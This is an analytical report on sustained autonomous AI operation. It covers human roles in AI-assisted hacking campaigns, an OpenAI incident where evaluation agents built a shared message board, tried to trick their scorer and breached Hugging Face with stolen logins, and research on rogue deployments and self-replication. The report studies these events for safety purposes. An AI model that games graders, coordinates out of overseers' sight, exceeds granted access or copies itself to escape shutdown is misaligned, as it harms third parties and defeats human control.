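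The agent also became confused about what it was. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after wrongly deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Nobody had planned that recovery, and Anthropic couldn't fully explain it.

A second phase later in 2025 went much better. Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the agent better records of its customers and stock, and made it check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Weeks in which the shop sold at a loss largely disappeared. Because Anthropic changed the model and the tools together, we can't tell how much each contributed. People still packed the orders, filled the shelves, and stepped in when the agent had trouble with a customer.

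## Comparing misuse campaigns with measured coherence

A campaign's length and a model's time horizon measure different things. A 16-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of a single task the model does unaided, measured by how long an expert would work on it. The 1,008 hours in a six-week campaign are calendar time, which includes nights, waiting and everything people did to keep the work going.

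The same six weeks could also contain very different work. Suppose they held 240 hours of expert work. An agent with a 16-hour horizon might finish about 110 of 120 unrelated two-hour tasks at the first attempt. But if the work was a single chain in which any uncorrected mistake ruined the result, the agent's chance of finishing would be about 1 in 33,000. Both figures come from a simple model that Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

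### A constant rate of failure

Ord looked for the simplest pattern that would explain METR's early results. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of a human's work and not of clock time. The chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. We would expect this pattern if a long task were a string of subtasks that all had to succeed, and if agents seldom repaired earlier mistakes.

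With a 16-hour half-life, an 80-hour task is five half-lives long, so a single attempt succeeds about 3% of the time. Now suppose a person cuts the task into ten 8-hour pieces, checks each result and has the agent repeat the piece until it succeeds. Each piece has a 71% chance per attempt, and the whole job takes about 14 attempts. In general, a task of length *T* cut into *n* pieces takes

$$n \cdot 2^{T/(nh)}$$

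attempts on average. If each check takes ten minutes, the person spends less than two and a half hours on the job. Including the repeats, the agent does what would take an expert 113 hours. The person's share is about 2% of the total, and it raises the chance of finishing from 3% to near certainty.

Having a person check the pieces also makes it harder to tell how good the agent is. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. The model's chance of finishing the 80-hour task alone would be about 1 in 35,000 at the bottom of that range and 43% at the top. With a person checking the pieces, the task gets done in both cases, in about 28 attempts at the bottom of the range and about 11 at the top.

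### Where the model may not hold

A constant failure rate implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that it was four to six times shorter, so agents were less reliable on short tasks than the model predicts. Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve,

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

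in which the failure rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. He found values around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. That persuaded Ord, who withdrew his hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. On Hamilton's curve, agents do better than Ord first thought on tasks longer than their horizon and worse on shorter ones.

A mix of easy and hard tasks would make the average failure rate seem to fall even if it stayed constant within every task, so a falling average doesn't show that an agent becomes safer the further it gets into a task. Such a mix may explain OpenAI's completion rates. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't separate these two explanations, and tries to separate them with repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a task should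 be exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long.

In METR's data, the strongest models tend to succeed both times more often than that. Zhao found no model whose repeated runs show a falling failure rate, and the runs suggest a rising one for all five frontier models in METR's older dataset. The newer dataset is less clear, because none of the ten frontier models showed a significant rise when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. The apparent rise could also mean that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for an AI. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a 2026 study, supports a real rise. It found that failures accelerated as agents worked and that performance could collapse within 16 self-directed steps.

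For the 80-hour job, the choice of curve matters much more if the agent works alone than if someone checks the pieces, when it hardly matters. The table also repeats the calculation with a 40-hour horizon, the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. The repeated calculation assumes that each curve keeps the same shape.

| | 16-hour horizon: success in one attempt | 16-hour horizon: attempts for ten checked pieces | 40-hour horizon: success in one attempt | 40-hour horizon: attempts for ten checked pieces |
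|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3% | 14.1 | 25% | 11.5 |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 16% | 15.8 | 35% | 13.0 |
| METR's logistic curve | 17% | 15.0 | 33% | 12.0 |

The newer horizon makes unaided success much more plausible. At that horizon, one attempt in three or four would finish work that takes an expert two weeks, at least on tasks like METR's.

The attempt counts are probably too low, because they assume that a piece the agent has just failed is no harder than average. If pieces instead differ in difficulty in the way that would turn constant failure rates into METR's curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon needs 20 attempts instead of 15 to finish ten pieces. It also fails about a quarter of pieces more often than it succeeds. If the pieces were 16 hours long, the average number of attempts would be infinite, because the agent would almost never finish the hardest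 ones.

Splitting the work into smaller tasks also has limits. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. An operator who splits half-hour tasks into five-minute ones may therefore add more checking without making the work much easier for the AI.

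### Two readings of the campaigns

The *short-pieces reading* is that people supplied the persistence, and the campaigns show only that agents are skilled at pieces of work lasting a few hours. The *nearly-autonomous reading* emphasizes how little the people did. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, they worked for minutes per stage while Claude worked for hours. On this reading, the campaign was close to autonomous if software could do most of that human work.

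The worked example is compatible with both, so counting the minutes operators spent can't settle the question. We need to know what they decided in that time and whether a script would have produced the same decisions.

For GTG-1002, Anthropic reports enough to go through the decisions one at a time:

| What the operators did | Could they have written it into software? |
|---|---|
| Chose the targets | A list would do, but somebody has to want something from the organisations on it |
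| Persuaded Claude that the work was defensive | Largely, since a cover story is reusable |
| Approved the move from scouting to attack | Depends on how often they said no |
| Authorised the use of stolen logins, especially on sensitive systems | Depends on how often they said no |
| Settled which data to take and keep | Partly, since Claude had already ranked the data by value |
| Checked whether Claude's findings were real | Often, where a login either works or doesn't |
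| Passed access on to other teams | The transfer, but probably not the reasons for it |

The approvals matter most here, and they are the hardest to judge. A script that always answered yes could have replaced the operators if they approved everything Claude proposed. But if they turned down, say, three proposals in ten because the target looked like a trap or the findings looked invented, they were using judgment that a simple script lacks. Anthropic published how many minutes the operators spent, but not how many proposals they refused.

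Automating the checks would be enough only if the automated check were good. Suppose software replaces the person in the 80-hour job. It never rejects good work, but it accepts some failed pieces as finished, and any such piece ruins the job. With a constant failure rate, the chance that all ten pieces are sound is:

| Failed pieces the check misses | 16-hour horizon | 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
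| None | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 92% | 97% |
| 10% | 67% | 86% |
| 50% | 15% | 49% |
| All | 3% | 25% |

As horizons grow, a mediocre check becomes good enough for many purposes, which makes the nearly-autonomous reading more plausible. This was probably much less true of GTG-1002. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model the group used in 2025, but METR originally estimated horizons of 86 minutes for Claude Opus 4 and 114 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1, both released that year. A model with a two-hour horizon would have about a 2% chance of finishing an 80-hour chain alone on METR's curve, and a far lower chance on the other two. If the chain were split into 80 one-hour pieces and the failure rate were constant, the model would need about 113 attempts in total. Any long chain of work in the campaign therefore very likely depended on somebody or something to divide it up and catch the failures.

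The framework did some of the work of dividing the campaign into tasks, which supports the opposing view. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 of the attack techniques in MITRE's catalogue, no more than dozens of medium-risk accounts used. They attribute the difference to its scaffold, which people wrote but which then needed little of their time.

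Other campaigns support different readings. The operator in the Mexican breaches kept rewording refused requests and correcting the agent, which fits the short-pieces reading. In the Russia-linked campaign whose agents rebuilt detected malware, software did both the checking and the relaunching. The nearly-autonomous reading seems right for that one loop, although a person still chose the targets.

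The short-pieces reading better describes what happened in most of these campaigns. The nearly-autonomous reading is more convincing as a claim about how much work it would take to remove the person from the stages where the outside world provides a quick test. It is weakest for decisions that have no such test, like which secrets are worth having or when to give up on a target. But models are also getting better at judgment. Faisal described Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on METR's evaluation-design test, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

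### How benchmarks mislead in both directions

METR's tasks contain no security team trying to remove the agent and no AI company trying to ban it. These risks grow with the time an operation takes, regardless of how difficult the task is. If an operation has a 5% chance of being shut down each day, it has a 90% chance of surviving for two days and a 21% chance of surviving for 30. A fast agent is therefore less likely to be discovered than a slow one with the same time horizon. Failure also does more damage in a real attack, because a clumsy break-in can alert the victim and spoil every later attempt, while a failed benchmark run has no effect on the next one.

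Real networks are also less tidy than most test tasks. Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs and found that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to look for information. All of this suggests that a time horizon overstates what an agent could do in a live operation.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. A time horizon describes one attempt, but an operation can make many. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. If each break-in were an 80-hour task, 30 agents each tried one alone, and the failure rate were constant, agents with a 16-hour horizon would have a 61% chance of at least one success. With a 40-hour horizon, seven or eight would succeed on average. A spy or thief who isn't particular about victims could ignore the failures, so nobody would have to repair them.

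Trying new targets probably helps more than retrying the same one. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a METR task had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A new target may have a weakness that the last one lacked.

Benchmarks also tend to use general-purpose scaffolds, while some attackers build their own. METR ran five models on the same tasks with two scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes with one and 164 with the other, but the difference in scores was statistically significant for only two of the five models. Both scaffolds were general-purpose, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a purpose-built one would add.

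Rules against cheating can also make an agent look weaker. During METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use to score it. An evaluator has good reason to count that as a failure, even though a similar trick against a victim would be a success for a hacker.

These errors don't cancel out predictably. Active defence matters most in a long operation against one well-guarded target, such as espionage, while parallel attempts matter most for a criminal looking for any victim. The same horizon could therefore greatly overestimate what AI can do for a spy and underestimate what it can do for a thief.

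### How to measure the human contribution

The most useful evidence would be a log of every human intervention in a campaign, including what prompted it, what the person changed and what the agent did next. The log should cover approvals and refusals, and work away from the keyboard as far as investigators can reconstruct it. AI companies hold the prompts, but only material from the attacker's own machines, like the files Gambit Security found in the Mexican case, is likely to show the rest.

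Some of this evidence would be easy to publish. A company could report the longest stretch in which agents kept making useful progress without a human prompt, and whether progress slowed while the operators were apparently asleep. It could also report how often operators rejected the agents' proposals. A rejection rate near zero would strongly support the nearly autonomous reading.

Logs record what people did, but not what would have happened without them. To find out, researchers would have to rebuild a campaign on a copy of a victim's network and restart the agent from just before each intervention. In some reruns nobody would step in. In others, the agent would receive a fixed message to continue, an automatic check or advice from a second model. The human contribution is the success rate with the person minus the success rate without them. In the 80-hour example, the person did 2% of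 the work and raised the success rate by 97 percentage points. If the fixed message recovered most of that difference, the person had mainly been getting the agent to continue.

Removing one human function at a time and adding up the effects could give a misleading total. The 80-hour job needs both the check and the relaunch, so removing either one reduces success to 3%, and each would seem to account for the full 97-point drop. Researchers would also have to remove both together, and either report the joint effect or divide it between the two.

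Distinguishing a constant failure rate from Hamilton's curve would take a fair number of reruns. With a 16-hour horizon, a constant failure rate predicts one or two successes in 50 unaided attempts at the 80-hour task, and Hamilton's curve predicts eight. Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths, several times each, and planting errors to see whether the agent recovers. Doing this with a rebuilt campaign would show how quickly the agent's chance of success falls the longer the operator is away, which can't be inferred from a campaign's duration or a time horizon.

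## Agents that built a shared memory on their own

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally ran something like a campaign without an operator. Agents in a security evaluation set up a message board on their own, used it for days to store notes and divide up work, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No person asked for the attack, chose targets or reworded refused requests, though people had launched the agents, set their task and paid for their computers.

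The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, and many of them probably had an impossible task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

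### Where the evidence comes from

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from a copy of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents’ actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the data, chose the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI’s own technical report, published the same day, drew partly on their work, so the two accounts aren’t fully independent.

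Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had AI agents do most of the reading. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. Message counts and times are probably more reliable than descriptions of teamwork.

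### The wiped board and its replacement

The agents installed software from the same internal package store, Artifactory, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On May 12, during a training run, one agent left a note in the store asking for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and over the following weeks the store became a message board.

On July 4, heavy traffic from agents knocked the store offline. OpenAI's staff replaced it with a fresh copy on July 6, which erased every message, and approved a restart of the experiments on July 7. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which covers a talk by OpenAI's executives, says the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down, but persistent agents started it again. But OpenAI writes that erasing the messages was a side effect of a security repair, and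 that the leaders handling it hadn't understood that agents were using the store to communicate. If so, the agents rebuilt something OpenAI had removed more or less by accident, rather than overcoming a deliberate ban on messaging.

The agents launched on July 7 started without any of the old notes. By 17:00 UTC the next day, some of them were again exchanging messages through the store, on a new board. At about 23:00, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, unaware of that board, started a second one. It had decided that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the store, and realised that it could write messages as folder names. Its first message was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages on the second board, which became the main one.

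The agents still tended to leave notes after the wipe erased the earlier ones. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, and some of that training took place while the earlier boards existed. OpenAI found that agents in training had sometimes left notes in shared systems as external memory. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone, and training reinforced the collaboration that followed. The tendency to build a shared memory could therefore persist in the model's weights even after the notes were gone.

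Agents independently built two boards within about six hours, so the rebuilding probably didn't depend on one unusually inventive agent. Two agents also separately invented personal mailboxes on the main board, about five hours apart. If someone wipes a memory like this and relaunches the same model under the same conditions, the agents may well build it again.

By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Most were looking for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them on impossible tasks. They targeted Hugging Face for data that might show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed online. The main attack began the next morning, and about 700 agents joined it. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

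### How work outlived the agents doing it

Each agent's budget limited how much it could do before its run ended. About ten hours after the main board appeared, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself to PHASEONE10841 and asked for its notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, and posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent learned from the file that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of source code, so it skipped that step.

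The successor then became one of the board's main organisers. It sent about a fifth of all assignments on July 9, but only about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor, sometimes through several other agents.

No person arranged this handoff, but OpenAI had made it possible by launching several agents on the same task. PHASEONE10841 was still working that evening, so its successor could ask about anything unclear in the notes. This made the handoff easier than one in which the first agent has already stopped and left only its files.

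The board also stored programs and longer documents. Agents had to split these into hundreds or thousands of short entries, and many wrote scripts to send and reassemble them. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 (77%). Some of the others were incomplete, in a few cases apparently because the sender had stopped partway through.

The board became hard to search. By the evening of July 9, the list of top-level messages had reached 14 megabytes. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 3.5 million tokens, too many to fit in a context window. The mailboxes helped because an agent could read the messages addressed to it without loading the whole list.

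Notes on the board also survived resets. The agents worked in containers, a kind of isolated virtual computer, which sometimes crashed and reset, returning an agent's memory to an earlier point. Some agents began to back up their notes on the board, and one found messages there that it had written but didn't remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets wiped out only 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, so the backups probably mattered a lot to a few agents and little to the rest.

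In the human-built campaigns, software usually loaded the stored notes into each new session, but at OpenAI each agent had to find the board itself. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and 1,200 of them, at most about 6%, used the board. Many of the others presumably could solve their tasks without the board or had too little budget to look for it.

Agents named owners for shared work and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop others from interfering. They also covered for one another. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate looked up how long the group had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and then restored the file from its own copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and left it in charge of the file. Another pair of agents agreed to look after each other's files if either crashed.

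Other attempts at coordination went badly. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when nobody answered. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another agent had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work.

### The mistake that everyone shared

Within hours of the board's appearance, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they expected a second check on whether an agent had found the flag by exploiting the intended weakness. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so its scorer would have accepted a calculated flag.

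PHASEONE10841 passed the mistake on to its successor as an established fact. Hundreds of agents then spent days on ways to satisfy or deceive a check that didn't exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. OpenAI reports that none of this work improved the agents' scores.

An agent could have exposed the mistake by submitting the flag and seeing whether it passed, but submitting ended the agent's run, so it couldn't report the result. The agents also thought that a failed submission would waste their only chance. Some agents left scripts that posted to the board after their runs ended. One of these revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but that wasn't enough to correct the mistake.

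A shared memory can make such a mistake harder to correct, because new agents learn it before they can try something else. An OpenAI employee who knew how the scorer worked could have corrected the mistake in one sentence.

The agents put a lot of effort into this mistake, and accounts differ on how much the board helped them. OpenAI writes that it let agents "pick up where others left off" and made the group far more capable than any individual agent. Wijk and colleagues are more cautious. They think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent wouldn't have reached alone, partly because some agents sacrificed their own tasks in experiments that helped the others. But the group didn't find the general cheat they were looking for during the period studied, and the team couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped the agents and how much had distracted them.

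There is strong evidence that stored work outlived individual agents, but weaker evidence that this made the group more successful, because neither account compares these agents with a similar group that had no board. The evidence of a benefit is strongest for the Hugging Face attack itself, where one agent posted logins or a working method and others used them within hours.

### What OpenAI's people and computers supplied

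The four functions that keep an operation going were split between the agents and OpenAI:

| | The agents | OpenAI's staff and systems |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing failure and restarting | Watched for crashes and took over from silent teammates | Launched the agents and reset crashed containers |
| Carrying context | Wrote, organised and read the notes | Ran the store that held them |
| Maintaining computing and access | Found logins and extra computing outside OpenAI | Supplied the models, the computers and budgets lasting several days |
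| Deciding whether to continue or change course | Chose projects and assigned the work | Set the original task |

OpenAI's researchers may have contributed most by launching agents. They started several big experiments from July 7 onwards, and many more agents joined the board after further batches began on July 10 and 11. No agent had to recruit the newcomers from outside or find computers for them.

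Many agents could run for several days, and OpenAI gave some of them far more tokens for reasoning than its customers can get. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board, possibly because they had more time to find it or to run out of legitimate ideas.

OpenAI also supplied the aim by instructing each new agent to retrieve a flag, so the agents didn't need the board to preserve the operation's purpose. These instructions worked a little like the doctrine files in the influence campaigns, except that the agents pursued them in a way OpenAI didn't want.

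Within that aim, the agents changed their plans considerably. In the first hours, most messages were about solving the tasks. By July 10, most were about tricking the scorer, and by the afternoon of July 11, most were about Hugging Face. This shows agents changing course without a person directing them more clearly than anything in Anthropic's misuse cases, although it covers days rather than weeks. Because the main plan rested on a mistake, the episode is better evidence that agents can redirect a large group than that they can do so wisely.

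It also helped the agents that nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop them. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advised the responders that they didn't need to stop it. After the July restart, nobody at OpenAI intervened until July 19. Those twelve days therefore don't show how long the agents could have kept going against a defender who was trying to stop them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

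### The stoppage on July 12

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, though they came from at least two batches that had started at different times. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause. They suspect that an outside process killed the agents, because so many stopped together and the researchers hadn't seen them discuss a shared deadline. The researchers didn't check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.

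GPT-5.6 Sol had identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven were gone by early that morning. Activity on Hugging Face then fell sharply. The loss of the agents probably explains much of the fall, but the attack had also revealed nothing useful about the scorer, which may have contributed. PHASEONE10841's successor seems to have stopped pursuing the attack before its transcript ended.

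The attack continued on a smaller scale. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents collected more Hugging Face logins on the afternoon of July 12 and downloaded a private dataset of 731 megabytes. Shortly after midnight, they copied some of Hugging Face's source code. Another agent, CDA23, had become an important coordinator by July 13. So the group could continue without its original leaders, at least for a day or two, while enough agents were still running.

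The notes, programs and stolen logins remained on the board after the stoppage, available to anyone who could read them. But notes can't launch an agent, and neither investigation reports that any agent launched a replacement for one that had stopped. The agents had prepared for individual losses by making backups and monitoring one another's work. These precautions fail when an agent and its backup stop together, which can easily happen if they run on the same infrastructure.

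A simple calculation shows how little time this leaves. Suppose 500 agents are still running, each lasts another two days on average, they stop independently, and nobody launches any more. The expected number left after *t* days is

$$N(t) = 500\,e^{-t/2}$$

About 41 agents would remain after five days, three after ten, and probably none after two weeks. These figures are invented. Better notes could help the remaining agents get more done before they stopped, but wouldn't change how many remained unless an agent could use the notes to start new runs.

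The agents had built a memory that outlasted their runs, but they had not secured a supply of new runs. The stoppage doesn't show that they were incapable of arranging a restart, because they apparently had no warning and had little reason to think about replacing themselves while OpenAI was launching new batches.

### Later agents that found the old notes

OpenAI kept running evaluations after July 13, so new agents could still find the board. Wijk and colleagues saw signs that a later group had rediscovered it. These agents adopted a method for signing messages that the first group had developed on July 13 after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. The team didn't investigate further because the period was outside its scope.

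The team's counts suggest that the later agents used the board differently. The copy of the board runs to July 19, but only about 390 of the roughly 70,700 entries that the team could sort into types of message were written after July 13. In contrast, 694 of the 5,855 files (12%) were written after that date. The later agents may have used the board more for storage than for conversation, or written messages in formats that the sorting rules didn't recognise.

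In the clearest case of later reuse, which comes from OpenAI, agents in a separate evaluation on July 19 found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to regain the administrator access that the first group had obtained six days before. The new agents ran on a different internal model with different final training. No agent had to hand the work over to them, and the agents that left the material may have stopped days earlier.

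New launches seem to have mattered more than the notes, although the wipe, the stoppage and this reuse differed in too many other ways for a firm conclusion. After the July 6 wipe, the agents had no notes, but OpenAI launched new agents and they had a board again within a day. After the July 12 stoppage, the notes were intact, but the investigators report no new batch joining over the next two days, and activity declined. On July 19, newly launched agents had the stored material, so they could build directly on the earlier work instead of repeating it.

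OpenAI's staff ended the operation by stopping the ExploitGym runs and disabling 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. They began stopping the runs on the evening of July 19 and had blocked new ones by July 20. They disabled the store sections early that day.

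## What sustained unsupervised operation would demand

OpenAI could end the July operation because it controlled the launches, the computers and the store. A misaligned system with no person helping it would have to secure all of these for itself. To keep an operation going for weeks, it would need:

- storage that survives resets
- something that starts the next run
- computing, and the means to pay for it
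- a check on its own records
- an aim that stays the same from one instance (one running copy of the model) to the next
- a way to recover after losing access

Agents have met several of these requirements separately, while people supplied the rest. How hard they are to combine depends largely on whether the system runs inside an AI company or has to keep itself running somewhere else.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

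METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed whether agents inside those companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR added in a later summary that the agents couldn't have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

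In early 2026, METR thought agents might be able to start a rogue deployment but not sustain it. It was also unclear why they would try to, since an agent that aims only to finish a task has no reason to keep going afterwards. Agents often overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

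The companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without anyone announcing it, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and didn't consider very relevant. The companies had no right to approve the published report, though. The finding's age is probably a bigger problem, since METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months.

The July agents don't quite fit METR's definition, because OpenAI had launched them and knew they were running, though not what they were doing. But they show how much an internal system gets for free:

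| Requirement | Inside a developer's systems | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Shared stores already exist | The system has to rent or take over a machine |
| Next run | Staff and software launch agents all the time | The system has to install a model and start it |
| Computing and money | The developer pays | The system has to earn or steal them |
| Check on records | Test results and colleagues' files, if the agents look | Mostly the results of its own actions |
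| Steady aim | Many instances share a model and a task, but new models keep arriving | The system can copy the same weights and instructions |
| Recovery | Easy if the developer isn't looking, hard if it is | Copies on separate machines could replace one another |

The July agents didn't control their own launches. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, suggests that if an agent had found an easy way to create more agents, it would probably have posted the method on the board and the group would have started a rogue deployment. The agents that gained administrator access on July 19 may have had the necessary permissions, but OpenAI shut them down soon after.

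The missing step may be small. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) point out in *Ecology of AI Agents* that companies already train some models to delegate work to other agents. An agent that starts another agent may therefore be doing something ordinary. In a rogue deployment, the new agent would also have to keep running after the first agent's task ended and its budget ran out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, considers unsupervised operation inside and outside the company. Inside, the model could launch an unsupervised instance of itself, either on its own chips or through privileged access to a model already running. Anthropic thinks this would be a significant risk only if the instance could keep operating effectively. To operate outside, the model would copy its weights to another server. That would be dangerous even if the model then achieved nothing,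 because criminals might steal the weights from a poorly protected server.

Persistence therefore matters more for the internal risk, and it is also easier to achieve internally because the company supplies much of what it requires. Monitoring could end an internal deployment at any time, and a deployment that lasted would also face safeguards not yet planned when it began.

### Copying a model to new machines

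Research on the outside setting has mostly asked whether a model can copy itself to another computer and run there. In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. A 2025 benchmark, RepliBench, divided the necessary skills into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting the model up on new computers, and persisting there. On 15 of its 20 task groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a 7% chance of success per attempt is enough to reach that standard. RepliBench also tested each skill separately, so it couldn't show whether a model could combine them.

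In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". They found two usable studies, whose results conflicted. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, and results have changed a great deal since.

In May 2026, the research group Palisade published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which reported the first test that combined breaking into a machine with copying a whole working system onto it. The researchers gave an agent one prompt, telling it to break into a named machine and install a copy of a model and the scaffold there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The headline success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The last column here includes them, because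 with nobody to reword the prompt, a refusal ends the attempt just as a crash does.

| Model doing the work | Success, excluding refusals | Success, including refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released the three Claude models within nine months, so the improvement was very fast. But the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than copying themselves. When Qwen didn't refuse, it succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. A line of copies started by Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore continue with a much less capable model.

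Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell most at the handoff, when the agent that broke in had to start a second agent with a fresh context window to do the copying. The first agent gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second found the model's files in only 26%. Air and colleagues attribute the typical failure after the handoff to full context windows and transfers that took too long.

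The team also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a prompt on a machine in Canada and then left it alone. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. This is the clearest case so far of agents launching their own successors without human intervention.

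It doesn't show how often a chain like this would work. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, 19% of attempts succeeded at the first machine, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in 900 would get through all three. The researchers could study the later stages because they saved each successful copy and restarted from it themselves, more than a hundred times at the second machine and more than four hundred at the third. An agent that could notice its own failures and try again would do better than one in 900.

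Air and colleagues also chose the aim, named the target and provided machines with suitable graphics processors. They gave each target one easy weakness and no defences, and stored login details where the agent could find them. They expect the main obstacle outside a laboratory to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model.

Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may be unable to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities because they can't, for example, release a replicating system onto the internet to see how it fares. Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped using autonomous replication as a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards or delays a release.

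### Paying for the computing

The open models in the Palisade tests were cheap to run. Air and colleagues put the rental cost at $1 to $2 an hour for Qwen3.6-27B and $5 to $8 for Qwen3.5-122B. One copy running continuously would therefore cost $24 to $48 a day for the smaller model and $120 to $192 for the larger one.

In the simulated vending business described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 made about $7,500 in a year, or roughly $20 a day, which wouldn't quite pay for the cheapest option. The comparison is loose, because the simulation confined the agent to one small business and better models have come out since. But each additional copy would also have to cover its own costs, and the agent would need a way to receive and spend money.

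In February, Anthropic thought that if Claude Opus 4.6 escaped, it might well shut down because it ran out of money or hit technical errors, even if nobody tried to stop it. But Anthropic found this only weakly reassuring. It was more reassured by the likelihood of catching an escape attempt, the lack of evidence that the model had hidden goals, and the limited harm it could do if it escaped.

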